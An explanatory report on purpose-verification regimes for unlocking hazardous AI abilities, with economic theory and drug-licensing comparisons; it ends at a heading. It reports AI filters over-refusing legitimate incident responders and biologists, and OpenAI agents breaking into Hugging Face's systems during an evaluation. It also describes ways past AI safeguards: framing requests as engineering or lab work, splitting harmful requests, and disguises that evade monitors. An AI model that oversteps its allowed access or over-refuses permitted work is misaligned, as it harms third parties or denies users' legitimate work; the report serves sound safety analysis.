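# Purpose verification for unlocking hazardous AI model behaviours

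## What it means to unlock a model behaviour for a stated purpose

A purpose verification regime grants access to something risky only to people whose stated use a gatekeeper has checked and accepted. Pharmacists, export offices, research archives and banks have worked under such rules for decades. AI developers now apply them to some abilities of their strongest models, which can write code that breaks into a computer or help redesign a virus. The developers block these abilities for the general public but open them to users who show who they are and how they plan to use the abilities.

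An unlockable behaviour is an ability that the developer blocks by default and permits for approved users. Users get approval through a trusted access programme. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced one for security work in February. In June Anthropic released a single model under two names. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5, which has its safeguards on. Claude Mythos 5 has some of them off, and Anthropic reserved it for a small group of organisations (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*).

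### Dual-use abilities

Something is dual-use when it serves both legitimate and harmful ends. OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code". A programmer may want to fix the flaws before release, but someone who has obtained another company's code can type the same words to look for a way to break in.

*CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 430 vulnerable programs that covers three stages of security work, each more dangerous than the last. An analysis explains what is wrong with the program. A proof of concept is a small input or script that shows the flaw is real, for instance by crashing the program. An exploit uses the flaw to take control of the machine or steal its data. Defenders need proofs of concept too, because running one before and after a repair shows whether the repair worked, but some are very close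 to an exploit. Security experts graded each one from 1 to 4, with 4 meaning that almost no work remained before an attack. A DeepSeek model produced working exploits in 26 of 27 tasks when given a grade 4 proof of concept, and in 15 of 27 when not given one.

Gene therapies use adeno-associated viruses for delivery. Anthropic tested its models on predicting how a genetic change affects the assembly of such a virus's outer shell, and Mythos-class models beat software built specially for proteins. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. Sometimes the harmful step is part of the beneficial work. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) points out that makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against.

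*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) calls requests like these the grey zone. Whether an answer does harm depends on who asked and why, and the text of the request may not include either fact.

### How developers hold a model back by default

The oldest method is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to comply when a request looks safe and to decline when it looks harmful. The outcome therefore depends on the intent that the wording suggests. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that this is brittle. They asked OpenAI's o3 model in two ways for the same technical figures on setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. The model answered in full when the request read like an engineering exercise but refused when the wording was blunter.

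OpenAI's replacement, which it first used in GPT-5, grades the answer instead of the asker. During training each answer earns a reward

r = h × s

where h is its helpfulness and s its compliance with the safety policy, both between 0 and 1. A clear violation has s = 0 and earns nothing, however helpful it is. A general answer that stays within the policy earns something. The model then has less need to guess at intent, although a specialist with a good reason for wanting the details gets the general answer along with everybody else. General answers are not always safe either: Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSafeIntent*, tested twenty models and found that high-level replies to ambiguous requests often still gave away something harmful.

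Developers add classifiers on top. A classifier is a separate automated filter that reads requests or answers and blocks those it scores as dangerous. For Fable 5, Anthropic sorts security requests into four groups:

- prohibited uses, such as ransomware
- high-risk dual use, such as penetration testing (an authorised mock attack) and writing exploits
- low-risk dual use, such as scanning publicly accessible systems
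- benign uses, such as installing patches

The filter is meant to block everything in the top two groups. It also blocks a large fraction of the low-risk group as a safety margin. Anthropic expects to keep blocking the high-risk dual-use work until it has better ways to limit access to "known good actors", so that work is the obvious candidate for unlocking.

When the filter blocks a request to Fable 5 or 5.1, the system can pass the request to a weaker model and tell the user, so the conversation can continue. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* lists Opus 5 as the replacement for biology and Opus 4.8 for offensive security. In August 2026 Anthropic narrowed the biology filter and cut these switches by about 85%. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, however, and Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 was not yet usable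 for professional biology research.

Most of the blocking now happens in these outer layers. Saebo and colleagues recorded 5,614 refusals from seven commercial models, and 5,586 of them came from the provider's filters or from a switch to another model. A company can therefore unlock a behaviour by relaxing a filter for one account, without changing the model. Alternatively, it can train a more permissive model and control who may use it. OpenAI trained its biology model GPT-Rosalind-5.5 not to refuse sophisticated questions, and relies on trusted access as the primary safeguard. Approving the wrong user presumably does more harm in that case, since the model itself will seldom refuse.

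Default blocks also stop people with legitimate purposes. In July 2026, during a security evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but the filters blocked them. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), these safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The staff finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

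### One software flaw at three levels of access

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) illustrates unlocking by comparing three levels of access: GPT-5.5 as the public gets it, GPT-5.5 for vetted defenders, and GPT-5.5-Cyber, a variant in limited preview for specialised work. The requests used in the comparison all concern one known flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites.

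The user begins by asking for a working demonstration of the flaw, with documentation. At the public level, either a filter flags the conversation and points the user to the trusted access programme, or the model declines to write attack code and offers defensive help, such as a tool that checks for affected versions. For a vetted defender, GPT-5.5 writes a vulnerable test server, the code that attacks it and the instructions.

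The user then asks the model to test that attack on a live server at a named address. GPT-5.5 declines, even for the vetted defender, and proposes a plan for checking the organisation's own systems. GPT-5.5-Cyber builds the attack, tries it on a local test service, takes over the service and reports details of the machine.

OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive than GPT-5.5 and did not intend it to be significantly more capable, so the levels differ mainly in what users are allowed to get from the model. That permission depends on the user's account and very little on how the requests are worded. Neither request gives a reason for asking, and nothing in the published exchange shows that the user owns the server at that address or has permission to test it. OpenAI tells vetted users that attacks on third parties' systems remain off limits, but an address alone does not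 show whose system it is. OpenAI acknowledges this gap and writes that broader access will need more confidence about who is using the model, which systems they target and whether anyone authorised the work. It has since reorganised the vetted levels as Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red.

### Five questions for an applicant

Anyone who controls access to an ability like this can ask who the requester is, what standing they have (a job, licence or institution that makes the request plausible), what their purpose is, and whether they have authority over the target, such as a server, a biological sample or a set of records. Later, whoever granted the access can ask what the requester did with it.

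Identity is the easiest thing to check and the easiest to overrate. Verifying it establishes who a person or organisation is, but not what they intend. Most programmes therefore combine several checks. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires a verifiable identity and affiliation, authority to apply on the organisation's behalf, and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. The applicant also promises to report any suspected misuse within 24 hours and declares that the answers are accurate. This declaration is an attestation, a formal statement that the gatekeeper accepts without independent proof. In security work, the target also matters. OpenAI restricts Daybreak to systems that the user owns, operates or has explicit authorisation to test.

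An applicant's identity, standing and authority over a target can be checked when they apply, because someone else holds a record of each. A government issues the passport, an employer or licensing board can confirm the applicant's post, and a server's owner can sign a contract for the test. The applicant's conduct can be checked only once use begins, and only if someone keeps logs. Anthropic retains all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks that span many requests.

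Purpose has no such record. When the gatekeeper decides whether to approve a request, the purpose exists only in the applicant's head, and the gatekeeper can observe only a statement about it. An honest applicant may also change their mind a month later, and then the form no longer describes what they are doing.

In practice, gatekeepers check evidence related to a requester's intention rather than the intention itself. OpenAI, for example, requires a purpose that fits the institution's mission. A vaccine laboratory has an ordinary reason to ask about viruses that an advertising agency lacks. This test catches implausible stories, but it is much less effective against someone who works at the laboratory and means harm, or against the sophisticated actors Anthropic worries about, who make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research.

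A reason typed into the conversation is even weaker evidence, because the user can invent it on the spot. Models respond to such reasons inconsistently. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 real requests that students made to three models from 2024 during a cyber defence competition. The models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation and 11.6% of the rest. When the researchers rewrote the refused prompts without the authorisation, the refusal rate on those tasks fell to 13.7%. Saebo and colleagues tested five newer models by opening each request with an explanation, such as a lab assignment or a penetration test for a client. Three models hardly changed. Claude Opus 5.5 helped with fewer of the safe requests. GPT-5.6 Terra became more permissive, and with the lab-assignment wording its refusal rate for risky requests fell from 54.5% to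 20.8%. Because a model can't check a stated reason against anything outside the conversation, it risks either helping users who lie or penalising those who are honest.

### Four older regimes with the same problem

Doctors may prescribe controlled drugs only for a medical purpose. Exporters of dual-use goods, such as precision machine tools and certain chemicals, need a government licence that depends on who will use the goods and for what. Statistical offices and archives open confidential records to researchers with an approved project, often in a data enclave, a controlled environment where they can analyse the data but not take it away. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require banks to identify customers, understand why they want an account and watch how they use it.

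These regimes are worth comparing with AI because refusing everybody would defeat the point of having the drug, machine tool, data or account. Most applicants have a good use for it, and the harm depends on what a few recipients do after the gatekeeper approves them. The regimes differ in how much the gatekeeper can see after that. Pills and machine tools leave the gatekeeper's premises, whereas a data enclave or bank account can be observed for as long as anyone uses it. A developer can also observe the use of a model that runs on its own servers, although users can copy the answers and use them elsewhere.

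### Six routes of evasion

The same six terms cover the ways people get around these checks in medicine, exports, data, banking and AI.

| Route | What happens | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| False purpose | A real applicant lies about the intended use. | A tenant rents a flat "to live in" and lets it to tourists. |
| Borrowed identity | The applicant uses a forged, stolen or rented identity, or a front company. | A teenager buys beer with a cousin's driving licence. |
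| Diversion | Someone obtains a thing properly, then passes it on or misuses it. | A patient gives leftover painkillers to a friend. |
| Splitting | Someone divides a suspicious request into parts that each look harmless or fall below a threshold. | An employee breaks up a large expense so that no single claim needs a manager's signature. |
| Insider help | Someone who works for the gatekeeper or for an approved user assists. | A doorman lets underage friends into a club. |
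| Substitution | Someone gets the same thing from a source that has no gate. | A teenager whom the cinema turned away watches the film online. |

False purpose, where an applicant lies about the intended use, is hard to tell apart from diversion, where an honest applicant later turns the access to another use, because the resulting misuse can look the same from outside. Better questions at the application stage might catch a false purpose, but they cannot catch diversion, since the applicant has not yet thought of the other use. To guard against diversion, a gatekeeper needs to monitor users after granting access, or at least have a rule to enforce. OpenAI, for example, forbids Daybreak users to resell their access or extend it to outsiders.

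Attackers use splitting to get past a filter that judges each request separately. Wybitul describes attackers who replace one plainly harmful question with a series of mundane ones, none of which a model would normally refuse. With insider help, an attacker can get access through an organisation that has already passed the check, so OpenAI expects approved biology customers to have insider-risk controls and a named person who oversees the access.

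Substitution avoids every check, because the user switches to a model that has none. Hugging Face's staff did this for a good reason, but an attacker could have downloaded the same model. The three open-weight models that Saebo and colleagues tested refused 15 of 3,870 requests in total, and each completed 59% to 64% of the risky tasks whose results the researchers could verify. A gate therefore protects only what the model behind it can do better than the best ungated model. Anthropic bases part of its policy on this comparison. It tries to stop Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models would miss, but allows it to find the rest.

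## Theory: when a stated purpose tells the gatekeeper anything

If a gate guards something that attackers cannot get elsewhere, the gatekeeper has to decide how much weight to give an applicant's stated reason for wanting it. Economists have studied similar problems since the 1970s, mostly involving job applicants, sellers and criminals, and their models give fairly precise conditions under which a statement of purpose is informative.

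### Statements that cost nothing

Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker can make freely and the listener cannot check. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) explains it with an employer, Rayco, and an applicant, Sally, who knows her own ability. Rayco wants to give Sally a demanding job if she is able and an easier one if she is not. If Sally would be unhappy in the wrong job, she has no reason to lie, and Rayco can ask her. But if the demanding job pays better and Rayco can't easily monitor performance, Sally wants that job whatever her ability. She will say she is able either way, so Rayco learns nothing from her answer.

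An application for a hazardous ability resembles the second case. Each cell in the table below gives the applicant's gain first and the gatekeeper's second. L is the harm a malicious user does, relative to the benefit of admitting one honest user.

| | Approve | Refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Honest applicant | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Malicious applicant | 1, −L | 0, 0 |

If the gatekeeper approved people who wrote "vaccine research" more often than others, malicious applicants would write it too, and the same goes for any other wording. In equilibrium, where nobody can do better by changing strategy, every statement that applicants actually make therefore has the same chance of approval. In his MIT lecture notes *Cheap Talk*, Wolitzky (2024) gives a sender who always wants a yes as a standard case in which no equilibrium is informative. In *When Can Communication Be Informative?*, Kamada and Siththaranjan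 (2025) prove that, for yes-or-no decisions in general, cheap talk can inform only if both sides want a yes in some situations and both want a no in others, a condition that fails here because applicants never want a no.

So the gatekeeper has to rely on what they believed before reading the form. If one applicant in 1,000 is malicious, approving everybody is worthwhile as long as L is below 999, and refusing everybody is better when L is above that.

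*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that when a speaker's interests differ slightly from the listener's, the speaker reveals a range in which the truth lies, and that communication becomes more informative as their preferences become more similar. Suppose honest researchers need amounts of access spread evenly between 0 and 1. The gatekeeper wants to grant exactly what each one needs, but each researcher wants a small amount b more, and both sides' losses grow with the square of the error. In the version of the model that Wolitzky works through, the cut-off between two groups falls at 1/2 − 2b. With b = 0.1, researchers who need less than 0.3 request basic access and get 0.15, while the rest request advanced access and get 0.65. Someone who needs exactly 0.3 would like 0.4, which is equally far from both grants, so nobody gains by requesting the wrong level.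 Once b reaches 0.25, requests carry no information.

A form can therefore help sort honest users into levels of access, even though it can't pick out an attacker who wants the top level regardless.

A gatekeeper with more than two possible answers is a partial exception. Lipnowski and Ravid (2020), in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, find that speakers who want the same thing whatever the truth is can gain credibility by making self-serving information less precise. In one of Wolitzky's examples, a seller has two products and a customer will buy at most one. The seller only wants a sale, so has no reason to lie about which product is better, and telling the customer which one is better raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Wolitzky doubts that such results are robust, because they depend on the seller not caring which product sells.

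An attacker usually cares which abilities are unlocked, since only some help with an attack. A gatekeeper could exploit this by granting only what the stated purpose requires. Someone who claims to be installing patches and gets help only with patches has gained little if they wanted an exploit. But the tactic fails for the most dual-use requests, where the stated purpose and the attack require the same answer.

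Real people are also more honest than these models assume. Farrell and Rabin cite a bargaining experiment in which people who could talk beforehand did better than theory allows, and infer that some people tell the truth even when lying would benefit them. Asking about purpose may therefore deter some casual misusers, though it is presumably less effective against someone already planning a serious crime.

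### Claims that cost liars more

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, asked how an employer could learn about applicants whose word was worthless. In the paper's example, some workers produce 1 and others produce 2, and the employer can't tell them apart. A level y of education costs the first group y and the second group only y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with education of at least y\*, and 1 to everyone else. The less productive workers do without the education if

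1 > 2 − y\*

and the more productive workers acquire it if

2 − y\*/2 > 1.

Both conditions hold whenever y\* lies between 1 and 2. Education does not make anyone more productive in this example. It separates the groups only because it costs the less productive group more. If it cost everybody the same, both groups would make the same choice.

At an access gate, the burden of producing the evidence must be smaller than the value of access for an honest applicant and larger than the value of access for a liar. This condition is harder to meet than in Spence's labour market, where both groups stand to gain the same rise in pay. Suppose access is worth 10 to a researcher and 100 to an attacker. A fee large enough to deter the attacker would also deter the researcher. Requiring a ten-year publication record might work, since the researcher already has one and an outsider would need ten years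 to build it. In Spence's example, raising y\* within the range that separates the two groups makes the productive workers worse off and changes nothing for the others. Likewise, once the evidence is demanding enough to keep liars out, more paperwork burdens only honest applicants.

Attackers can obtain a signal more easily by stealing it. An attacker who uses someone else's identity also gets that person's record, and an insider already has a real one. Even a genuine record shows standing more than purpose, because a virologist who means harm can earn one as easily as a colleague who doesn't. Spence similarly argues that a characteristic can be a useful signal for one kind of job and useless for another.

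*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk at one end of a continuum and verifiable proof, where speakers can stay silent but cannot lie, at the other. An attestation falls somewhere between them, because an applicant caught lying can lose an account or a job, or be prosecuted. Its value as evidence therefore depends on how likely a lie is to be discovered and how much the applicant has to lose.

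### Why most of the people turned away are honest

Suppose a gatekeeper has evidence that separates malicious applicants from honest ones fairly well. Out of 100,000 applicants, 100 are malicious. A check based on this evidence rejects 90% of the malicious applicants and 5% of the honest ones.

| | Malicious | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |
| Rejected | 90 | 4,995 | 5,085 |
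| Admitted | 10 | 94,905 | 94,915 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 rejected applicants, or 1.8%, are malicious. The check still cuts the share of malicious users from one in 1,000 applicants to about one in 9,500 admitted users. But it turns away about 55 honest people for every attacker it stops, and a rejection is very weak evidence that someone is dangerous.

Tightening the check makes that ratio worse. If a stricter version rejected 99% of the malicious applicants and 20% of the honest ones, it would stop nine more attackers but turn away 14,985 more honest people. If the rejected applicants instead got a second review, with the same accuracy as the first check and independent errors, only about 250 honest applicants would still be rejected, but nine more attackers would get in, for a total of 19.

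### Detection after approval

So far the number of malicious applicants has been fixed at 100, but attackers can decide whether applying is worth the trouble. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, treats crime as an ordinary choice: people offend when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and resources. For an access gate, this means that an attacker applies when

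p[(1 − q)B − qF] > c

where p is the chance of approval, q the chance of later detection, B the gain from misuse, F the penalty and c the cost of applying. An undetected attacker gains B, and a detected one loses the gain and pays F.

Let B = 100, F = 50 and c = 1, and let p = 0.1, as in the example above, where the check admitted 10% of the attackers.

| Case | Left-hand side | Does the attacker apply? |
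|---|---|---|
| q = 0.1 | 8.5 | Yes |
| q = 0.1, chance of approval halved | 4.25 | Yes |
| q = 0.1, penalty doubled | 8.0 | Yes |
| q = 0.2 | 7.0 | Yes |
| q = 0.7 | −0.5 | No |

Halving the chance of approval, p, lowers the attacker's return more than doubling the chance of detection, q, does. But lowering p can only shrink the return towards zero, and p would have to fall to about 0.012 before an attacker who faced q = 0.1 gave up. Raising q can make the return negative, and then applying isn't worthwhile however easy it is to get approved. In this example, the return turns negative at q = 0.6. If the attacker's chance of approval were 95%, the same as an honest applicant's, that threshold would rise only to 0.66. A much better application check therefore hardly changes how much detection the gatekeeper needs.

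The inequality also treats each application separately. If an attacker keeps reapplying under new names, and each application has an independent 10% chance of approval, the chance of at least one approval in 20 attempts is 88%. Identity verification helps because it lets the gatekeeper link the attempts and identifies someone who can be prosecuted.

In Becker's model, a rare but severe punishment can deter as well as a frequent mild one, and it costs less to enforce. The same is true of the inequality, since detection only has to reach 15% when the penalty is 500. But Nagin reviews the research on ordinary crime in *Deterrence* and concludes that the certainty of apprehension deters more effectively than the severity of punishment. *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary from the US National Institute of Justice (NIJ), agrees, but it draws on an earlier essay by Nagin and so is not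 independent support. Detection has a further advantage for access gates, because closing an account takes away the gain as well as triggering the penalty.

Monitoring need not be very accurate if misuse takes many steps. *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs*, a blog post from the time of Claude 2 and GPT-4, imagines an attacker who needs 100 answers from a biology model. An automated monitor flags each harmful request with a probability of only 5%, and human experts review whatever it flags. The chance of catching the attacker before the end is

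1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 99.4%.

The monitor also flags 0.1% of harmless requests. If each of the 94,905 honest users above made 100 requests, reviewers would read about 9,500 false alarms. The base-rate problem applies here too, but a false alarm harms the user less than a rejection if the reviewer can clear it by reading the conversation. The 99.4% figure also depends on the monitor having an independent chance of catching each request. An attacker who finds a disguise that always works could make all 100 requests unnoticed. The post therefore recommends using several different monitors and banning anyone caught probing them.

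### Attackers whom penalties cannot reach

A threatened penalty has no effect beyond what the offender can lose. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 in assets, who will treat a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000. A front company with an empty bank account and an attacker who expects to die are both in this position. A foreign state's operatives may be safe from prosecution at home, and their employer pays for any account they lose.

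With F = 0, the attacker in the example applies unless detection reaches 90%. At q = 0.7, which was enough to deter the attacker before, the expected return is 3 against a cost of 1. If the ability is worth ten times as much to a state, detection has to reach 99% to deter it. Below these thresholds, monitoring can still interrupt the attacker and take away the gain, but it doesn't deter the attempt.

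A commenter on the blog post points out that a government can hire its own experts, so it has little reason to attack a model that only matches them. It has more reason when the model outperforms human experts or, as on Anthropic's virus-shell task, their specialised software.

### When detection comes too late

The inequality assumes that detection cancels the gain. If one answer is enough to do the damage, the attacker keeps the gain and the condition becomes

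p(B − qF) > c.

With the original penalty of 50, the attacker applies even if detection is certain, because the expected return is still 5. If F is zero, detection has no effect and the attacker applies whenever pB > c. The gatekeeper can then make approval rarer, make applying more expensive or withhold the ability from everyone.

Monitoring also becomes less effective when an attacker needs fewer answers. A monitor that catches 5% of requests has a 99.4% chance of stopping somebody who needs 100 answers, but only a 23% chance if they need five. The blog post's author doubted that a few answers would help much with a biological weapon, but conceded that the disagreement might be crucial. Models have become far more capable since then, so an attacker may well need fewer answers now.

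The number of attackers matters too. Suppose all ten attackers the check admitted go ahead, and monitoring has a 70% chance of stopping each one in time. The chance that at least one succeeds is 97%. With the 99.4% monitor, that chance falls to about 6%, which might be tolerable for credit card fraud but not for a pandemic.

In *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, Shavell (2003) compares intervening before an act, after the act and after the harm. Acting late makes sense when the authorities know less than the person they regulate, because the conduct supplies the missing information. Acting early makes sense when offenders are hard to catch or have too little to lose, so a town might fence its reservoir instead of waiting to fine polluters. Hazardous AI abilities meet both conditions. Only the applicant knows the purpose, which favours waiting to see what they do, but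 the most dangerous applicants may be beyond punishment and need to succeed only once.

Penalising the act before any harm occurs is a compromise. Shavell considers an act that brings the offender 50 and has a 10% chance of causing harm of 1,000. A penalty that applies only if the harm occurs will not deter anyone with assets below 500. A penalty of 100 that is certain to follow the act will deter anyone with assets of at least 50. The equivalent for an access programme is to punish a false declaration or a forbidden request even if no harm results.

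### Predictions

Records from medicine, exports, research data, banking and AI can test these models. If the models are right:

- Investigators who invent a purpose should pass gates that rely on a written statement about as often as honest applicants do. They should fail more often where the gatekeeper asks a third party for confirmation.
- Monitoring of use should reduce misuse more than longer application forms do. A form that sharply cut serious misuse on its own, with nobody checking the answers, would count against the cheap-talk result.
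- Tighter checks should turn away many honest applicants for each attacker they stop, especially where attackers are rare.
- Where evidence is expensive to fake, attackers should turn to borrowed identities, insiders and ungated sources more than to better stories.
- Penalties should restrain professionals with a licence or career to lose, but have little effect on foreign states and disposable front companies.
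- Where one shipment or one answer is enough to do the damage, gatekeepers should often discover the misuse only afterwards, even if they keep good logs.

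## How drug and export licences check purpose

US drug and export laws both require applicants to state a purpose. They also hold others responsible for the transaction, such as the pharmacist who fills a prescription or the company that ships a machine, and those parties could lose a licence or their business.

### Registering everyone who handles a drug

The Controlled Substances Act, the main US drug law, sorts drugs into five schedules by their potential for abuse and medical usefulness. Wayne State University's *WSU Controlled Substances Program Description* describes Schedule I drugs, such as heroin and LSD, as having a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use in the US. Doctors cannot prescribe them, so research is almost their only lawful use. Fentanyl is in Schedule II because hospitals need it. Controls loosen from Schedule II to Schedule V.

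The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) runs a closed system around these drugs. Anyone who makes, distributes, dispenses, imports, exports or studies them must register with the agency unless an exemption applies, as it sets out in *Special Registrations for Telemedicine and Limited State Telemedicine Registrations* (2026). Patients don't need to register. Registration is mostly a check of identity and standing. A doctor, for instance, needs a state licence to register. Someone without a registration can't buy from a legal wholesaler, however convincing their stated purpose.

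DEA also sets yearly quotas for Schedule I and II drugs, and manufacturers apply for a share. Quotas limit how much can be diverted in a year, though they don't check anyone's purpose. Distributors must watch for suspicious orders and report them to DEA. These are orders that are unusually large, unusually frequent or out of line with the customer's normal pattern. A wholesaler can notice that a small-town pharmacy is buying more opioids than the town could use, which no single prescription would reveal, but it will probably miss a pharmacist who diverts a few bottles a month.

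### One researcher, two routes to a Schedule I drug

*U.S. Attorney General Misses Legal Deadline to Issue HALT Fentanyl Research Guidelines* (2026), a press release from Students for Sensible Drug Policy, which campaigns against the war on drugs, describes a researcher who already had a Schedule II licence and wanted to work with a Schedule I drug. The researcher tried the standard application and, at the same time, a faster route that Congress created in July 2025.

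The standard route requires a research protocol. *Research protocols*, in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), lists its contents. The researcher supplies a CV, a list of publications and a statement of purpose, along with the amount of each drug, the number and species of subjects, the doses, the location and the security arrangements. The protocol also includes the institution's approval and the number of any grant.

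Under the rule *Action on applications for research in Schedule I substances*, which LegalFix reproduces, the DEA must send a copy of the application to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) within seven days. HHS then has 21 days, or 30 for a clinical trial, to judge the applicant's competence and the protocol's merits. Scientists at the FDA, the drug regulator within HHS, review the application and assess its purpose by asking whether the experiment makes sense. They can notice, for example, that a study of 20 mice doesn't need 50 grams of a drug. An impostor would have to invent a plausible experiment and find an institution willing to sign.

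The *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (2025), or HALT Fentanyl Act, created the faster route and permanently put fentanyl's chemical relatives in Schedule I.

| | Standard application | Notice under the HALT Fentanyl Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Any qualified researcher | Researchers testing a drug under an FDA investigational exemption, or whose work HHS, the Defense Department or Veterans Affairs conducts or funds |
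| Evidence of purpose | Full protocol | Grant, project or drug application number |
| Time limit | 7 days for DEA to forward it, then 21 or 30 for HHS | Work can start after 30 days if the researcher is already registered for Schedule I or II research; otherwise DEA has 45 days to register them or begin a refusal |
| Getting more of the drug | Written request, which the FDA approves or denies | Second notice, with an attestation that the research is still within its original scope |

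A researcher on the faster route does not have to tell DEA what the experiment is for. The notice gives the drug, the quantity, evidence of state permission and the grant or FDA number, which DEA can ask the funding agency to verify. In effect, the funder or the FDA vouches for the project. A grant number is harder to fake than a paragraph about purpose, because the agency has its own record of the grant. But a grant panel decides whether the science is worth funding, and presumably gives little thought to whether someone in the laboratory might sell the drug. The Act limits that risk by forbidding researchers to hold more than the amount stated in their notice.

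It also lets a registered researcher cover colleagues at the same institution, unless DEA refuses within 30 days. The researcher must name each colleague, authorise the work and accept that DEA will treat anything the colleague does with the drug as the researcher's own act when it considers suspending or revoking the registration. This gives the researcher a personal reason to monitor those colleagues.

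The researcher's notice got no reply, and the local DEA officers seemed largely unfamiliar with the law. Congress had given the Attorney General, who oversees DEA, until 16 January 2026 to issue rules for the new process. In February, BrainFutures' *The HALT Fentanyl Act* (2026), a guide for researchers, warned that DEA had not explained how or where to send a notice. Three senators later asked for a date for the rules, according to the Office of Senator Martin Heinrich's *Heinrich, Cassidy, King Press DOJ on Status of Bipartisan HALT Fentanyl Act*. The rules were still missing in July, and DEA's list of its actions from June to November 2026 doesn't include them. The Act took effect immediately, so a researcher could in principle begin 30 days after sending a notice, but few universities would want to store a Schedule I drug if DEA hadn't replied.

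After approval, DEA relies on the laboratory's records and on inspections. A researcher who wants to go beyond an approved protocol has to file a supplement, which gets the same review as the original. Nobody observes the experiments, so DEA is more likely to discover that some of the drug is missing than that the purpose has changed. A researcher who lied on the application can lose the registration and face prosecution.

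### Prescriptions have two gatekeepers

A prescription for a controlled drug is valid only if a practitioner issues it "for a legitimate medical purpose" in the usual course of professional practice. The eCFR's *Purpose of issue of prescription* puts a "corresponding responsibility" on the pharmacist, who can be penalised for knowingly filling a prescription that fails this test. Pharmacy Times' *Be Aware of Corresponding Responsibility* (2019) calls the prescriber and the pharmacist gatekeepers.

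The doctor and the pharmacist work from different evidence. The doctor can examine the patient and read the medical history, but relies largely on the patient's own report for evidence of pain. The pharmacist sees the prescription and the person at the counter, and can consult a prescription drug monitoring programme, a state database of the controlled drugs that pharmacies have dispensed. The pharmacist can also phone the doctor, which helps detect a forged prescription but not a doctor who sells real ones.

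The legal test concerns the doctor's purpose. If a patient invents back pain and a careful doctor believes it, the patient has committed an offence, but the doctor and pharmacist have not. Prescription databases are more useful against splitting, where a patient gets an ordinary-looking prescription from each of several doctors, but they can't show whether the patient takes the pills or sells them.

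A doctor who prescribes online has less evidence of why the patient wants the drug. Ryan Haight died at 18 of an overdose of Vicodin, an opioid painkiller he had bought from an online pharmacy on a prescription from a doctor who never examined him in person. Since 2008 a law named after him has generally required doctors to examine a patient in person at least once before prescribing controlled drugs online. DEA's new telemedicine rule, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, lets specially registered practitioners skip the examination if they check the prescription databases instead. They must search the databases of the patient's state, their own state, any state that shares data with either, and any other state where they have reason to think the patient could fill the prescription. DEA had proposed a nationwide search but found it impracticable. Pharmacies have until 2028 to start reporting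 data on these prescriptions, and the practitioners have until 2032.

### What a prosecutor has to prove

The Controlled Substances Act makes it a crime to distribute a controlled drug "knowingly or intentionally", except as the law authorises. Two doctors convicted of unlawful prescribing argued that they should be guilty only if they knew their prescriptions were unauthorised. The government wanted an objective standard and argued, according to SCOTUSblog, that the Act does not let a physician simply decide that any manner or volume of drug distribution is medicine.

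The U.S. Supreme Court sided with the doctors in *Ruan v. United States* (2022). It held that prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that a doctor knew or intended that the prescription was unauthorised, not just that the doctor meant to prescribe. Juries can still infer that knowledge or intent from how far the doctor strayed from normal practice. FDA Law Blog's *Good Doc, Bad Doc* (2022) notes that the decision also has implications for pharmacists.

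*Ruan* protects doctors who make honest mistakes, but it also makes a dishonest doctor harder to convict if the prescriptions look only careless. In such cases DEA can still revoke the doctor's registration, which doesn't require a criminal conviction. In October 2026 it published 16 decisions about individual practitioners, pharmacies and other organisations. Losing the registration can end a doctor's practice, so the threat may deter even doctors whom prosecutors could not convict.

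### Permits and notices for shipments abroad

Drugs that cross a border generally need permission from two governments. Under the United Nations drug convention of 1961, the importing country issues a permit to a named buyer for a stated quantity, and the exporting country authorises the shipment only after seeing that permit. The importing government is well placed to judge the purpose because it licenses the buyer and knows roughly how much of the medicine its hospitals use.

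Precursors, the chemicals used to make illegal drugs, are harder to control because many also go into medicines, perfumes or plastics. A second UN convention, from 1988, lets a country ask for notice before anyone exports the most sensitive precursors to it. The exporting government reports the exporter, importer, chemical, quantity and expected date, usually through the International Narcotics Control Board's PEN Online system. The importing government can then check whether the importer exists and needs that much, and object if it has doubts. If it doesn't reply, the shipment may well go ahead, so the protection depends on whether the office that receives the notice acts on it.

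The notices also cover only listed chemicals, so a drug maker can switch to an unlisted one. DEA was still proposing additions to its own list in July 2026. It has begun to involve shipping companies too. The agency seized five packages of chemicals used to make fentanyl, in a case that a company settled for $400,000, and then contacted about 520 logistics firms in Texas with advice on knowing their customers, according to DEA's *Diversion News August 2025* (2025).

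### Export rules for goods, users and uses

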